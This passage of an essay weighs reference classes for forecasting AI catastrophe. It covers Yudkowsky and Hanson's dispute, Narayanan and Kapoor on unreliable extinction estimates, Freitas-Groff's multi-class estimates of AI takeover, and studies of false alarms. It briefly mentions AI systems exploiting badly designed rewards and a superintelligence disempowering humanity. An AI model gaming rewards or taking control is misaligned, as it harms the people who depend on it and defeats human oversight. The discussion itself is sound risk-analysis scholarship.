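Supporters of the argument can cite the middle column, and critics can cite the last. Agreeing on a field wouldn't settle their disagreement, because each field contains both good and bad records.

Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), which describes three comparisons for an AI that improves itself. One critic had compared it to beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had compared it to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each brought faster growth, and he extrapolated that the next such change would make the economy double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a comparison, he would choose the origin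 of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. Whatever happens, we will be able to say afterwards which comparison was right.

He does accept forecasts from past cases when the new case is about as similar to them as they are to one another. For example, students who planned to finish their homework eight to ten days early, but finished one or two days early every time, will probably do the same next time. Two homework assignments are much more alike than the invention of farming and a self-improving AI.

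This is a good test for weak comparisons, but almost nothing we could compare with superintelligence would pass it. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes. Hanson replied in the comments that this reasoning also uses abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that people should look at how well those abstractions have served others.

### Estimates without precedents

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction from AI has no reference class, though they call this a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it compares them with. Choosing a class is harder for political events. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal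 from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate how often one should occur because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Researchers have no comparable way to extrapolate from today's AI systems to a loss of control.

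Without a comparison class or a theory, forecasters have to use their judgment, and they disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe, because it reveals little about how well someone estimates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a forecaster who never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events, would look as good as a perfect forecaster until somebody had scored many millions of forecasts.

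They conclude that governments shouldn't use these estimates to justify burdensome policies, such as restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download, because a government owes an explanation to the people it burdens and a guess doesn't provide one. This argument is persuasive, but it also applies to low estimates. A minister who did nothing because the risk was "only 0.38%" would be relying on the same kind of guess.

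### Trying several classes at once

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses many comparison classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's present resources that it would come to control. The table gives the weighted averages for the first 50 years.

| Class | Extinction, or a stand-in for it | Control of resources, or a stand-in for it |
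|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other suggested causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defects in consumer products | 2.3% | – |

Overall, he thought these classes supported starting estimates between 5% and 60% for AI control of human resources, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070.

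Even one class can give very different answers from the same facts about extinct animals, depending on which species it includes. About half the species of large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only species that counts as much more intelligent than the rest, the class suggests a 50% risk. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven caused no extinctions, so the average for great apes is 6.25%. If all 450 or so primates count, the average is 0.11%.

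Past inventions raise a similar problem. None has wiped out humanity, so Freitas-Groff used a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After *n* harmless inventions, the rule gives

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

If we count nine past inventions as threatening, the estimated risk from the next one is 5%, and if we count 99, it is 0.5%, so it matters whether atomic and hydrogen bombs count as one invention or two. Any count is also biased, because nobody would be here to count an invention that had wiped us out.

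The range for AI control also combines quantities that Freitas-Groff acknowledges are quite different. The figures for governments and companies are shares of the world's resources, while the figure for past inventions is the chance that a major one transforms society. Holding a 20% share of resources is different from having a 20% chance of taking over, and an AI that ran most of the economy on people's instructions might not have taken over at all.

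The range from 5% to 60% shows how much the answer depends on decisions Freitas-Groff made before he calculated anything. Another researcher could widen or narrow it by choosing other classes, whereas a poll's margin of error shrinks as pollsters ask more people. The exercise still helps show what a high or low estimate depends on. Most of his classes gave less than an even chance of extinction, and the highest figures came from what humans did to other animals. Someone who thinks extinction is likely therefore has to explain why humans are a better comparison than chimpanzees, asteroids or earlier inventions. Freitas-Groff meant his numbers as a starting point for such arguments.

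### Is AI different?

Many people who expect a catastrophe would reject all these comparisons. In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) thinks their case depends on the premise in the title. When sceptics point out that people have controlled slaves and other coerced populations for thousands of years, those who expect a catastrophe answer that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When sceptics say that humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly optimize anything, they answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to do so. AgentMa calls the premise philosophical because people derive it from the concept of intelligence rather than from observed cases. AgentMa also says that no evidence about existing systems can count against it.

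AgentMa also thinks such arguments predict badly, but offers little evidence of their track record. One example is the Russian revolutionaries, who argued intensely about their country's future without foreseeing how much economic development would depend on voluntary exchange and new businesses. AgentMa adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone should be even harder. But people can often predict what they can't explain. Doctors knew aspirin would relieve a headache long before anyone knew how it worked.

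In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) proposed collecting predictions of events supposedly unlike anything before them, then counting how many of the events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find when he chose this class, and asked why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead. Hanson answered that even a crude comparison is usually a big improvement on a detailed story about the case at hand. He may be right, but he didn't do the count, and the result would depend on how unusual an event had to be to qualify.

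The critics' comparisons are also assumptions. A comment on *But AI is Different*, from an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, says that grouping an unprecedented system with coerced populations or past panics is as hard to justify as keeping it separate. *AI is not normal technology* objects similarly to Narayanan and Kapoor, who have argued elsewhere that AI is a "normal technology". It criticizes them for inferring from AI's gradual effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, although a slow change can still be a change in kind.

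Another commenter, Vivek S, suggested treating each question separately. He thinks the history of technology is a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy. But he doesn't think the failure of electricity and television to automate all intellectual work shows that AI can't, because he sees a much clearer way for AI to do it. This seems right. AI differs from every earlier technology in some respects, but a difference matters only if it affects whatever made the earlier predictions come true or fail, and anyone who makes or rejects a comparison should be able to say how.

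### Counting false alarms

People often compare warnings about AI to earlier warnings that proved false. A list of false warnings has the same weakness as Laudan's list of successful but false theories, because it leaves out the other cases. Someone could just as easily list warnings that proved true, such as those about asbestos, tobacco and leaded petrol.

Even researchers who tried to count systematically got opposite results. In *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong started with 71 past alarms that experts and the literature had suggested as similar to the one about global warming. They kept the 26 that forecast a human catastrophe from people's effects on the environment, were endorsed by scientists, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. They judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate and predicted that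 the alarm over global warming would do harm too.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that other people had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. They counted a case only if regulators had acted on the alarm and scientists later became highly confident there was no danger. A claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer didn't count, because regulators had never acted on it. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unclear. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of this study used questionable criteria to label very uncertain risks as real.

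Neither figure is a base rate for alarms. Hansen and Tickner began with alleged false alarms, so their sample can't show what share of all alarms are false, and Green and Armstrong's figure depends on which alarms people happened to suggest.

### Grouping by what makes predictions succeed

An alternative is to group predictions by features that plausibly help them succeed, such as a tested background theory and a clearly observable outcome, regardless of subject or prestige. A prediction about AI might then belong with one about commuters rather than one about planets.

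Forecasting research gives this some support. Green and Armstrong (*Structured analogies for forecasting*, 2007) asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, but a method that made them list similar cases raised this to 46%. Experts who could think of at least two such cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (*Robust analogizing and the outside view*, 2012) found that forecasts of film revenues from similar films beat standard statistical models. In geopolitical tournaments, Chang, Chen and colleagues (*Developing expert political judgment*, 2016) improved people's accuracy by 6–11% with less than an hour of training in comparison classes and other techniques. But all these forecasters could draw on many earlier conflicts, films or political events.

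We can also try the method on theories. The table pairs a success with a failure from each of four fields. For each theory, we ask whether there were good independent grounds for the assumption most likely to be wrong.

| Prediction | Good grounds for the shakiest assumption? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An unseen planet is disturbing Uranus | Yes, Newton's law worked for the other planets | Right |
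| An unseen planet is disturbing Mercury | No, nobody had tested the law so precisely that near the Sun | Wrong |
| Wasps that share a host have more sons | Yes, selection favours copies of genes | Right |
| Animals leave a patch when it maximizes their energy gain | No, energy was only a substitute for descendants | Mostly wrong |
| About 6% of commuters will take the new railway | Yes, surveys of the same city's travellers | Right |
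| Higher inflation can keep unemployment low for good | No, people might come to expect the inflation | Wrong |
| GPT-4's final loss | Yes, smaller models trained in a similar way | Right |
| Extra computation should go mostly into larger models | No, the step size didn't suit the length of each run | Wrong |

The question separates the success from the failure in all four pairs, while knowing the field wouldn't help at all. Tossing a coin for each pair would get all four right one time in 16. But anyone who fills in such a table today already knows the results, so this is accommodation, and the evidence is much weaker than one in 16 suggests.

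The entry for Neptune shows how easily hindsight could have influenced the answers. A sceptic in 1845 could have written "no", because nobody had tested Newton's law that far from the Sun and Uranus was already deviating from its predicted orbit. A fair test would use people who don't know the outcomes and give them only documents from before each result.

Comparison classes work better for separate claims than for a whole theory. The claim that AI systems will exploit badly designed rewards has many close precedents, some decades old. The claim that a superintelligent system would disempower humanity relies on assumptions about its goals that nobody has tested on anything similar. A good record for the first claim shouldn't raise the base rate for the second just because the same people make both.

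### How the method can go wrong

Green and Armstrong, who had helped show that structured comparisons can work, also chose their alarms by explicit features. But their three conditions left out whether tested physics supported the alarm, as it does for global warming. Adding that condition would have put global warming in a class with other predictions from known physical mechanisms.

Green and Armstrong also had to judge how each alarm had turned out. Gelman knew two of the 26 well and disputed both judgments in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). Green and Armstrong had scored the forecasts about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, as −1, meaning that the truth lay in the opposite direction. That would imply that radon at home saves lives, but most experts think it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States.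 They had also given a −1 to the forecasts about power lines and cancer, which Gelman thought deserved a 0, for no effect. Explicit criteria made these mistakes easier to find but didn't prevent them.

A pessimist about AI could choose features that group superintelligence with the arrival of humans, while an optimist could choose ones that group it with nuclear power. Either could keep adding conditions until only the cases that supported their view remained. Agreeing on the features before looking up any results would make this harder, as would having people from both sides score the same cases. If their scores for "good grounds" differed widely, that feature would be too vague to give a base rate.
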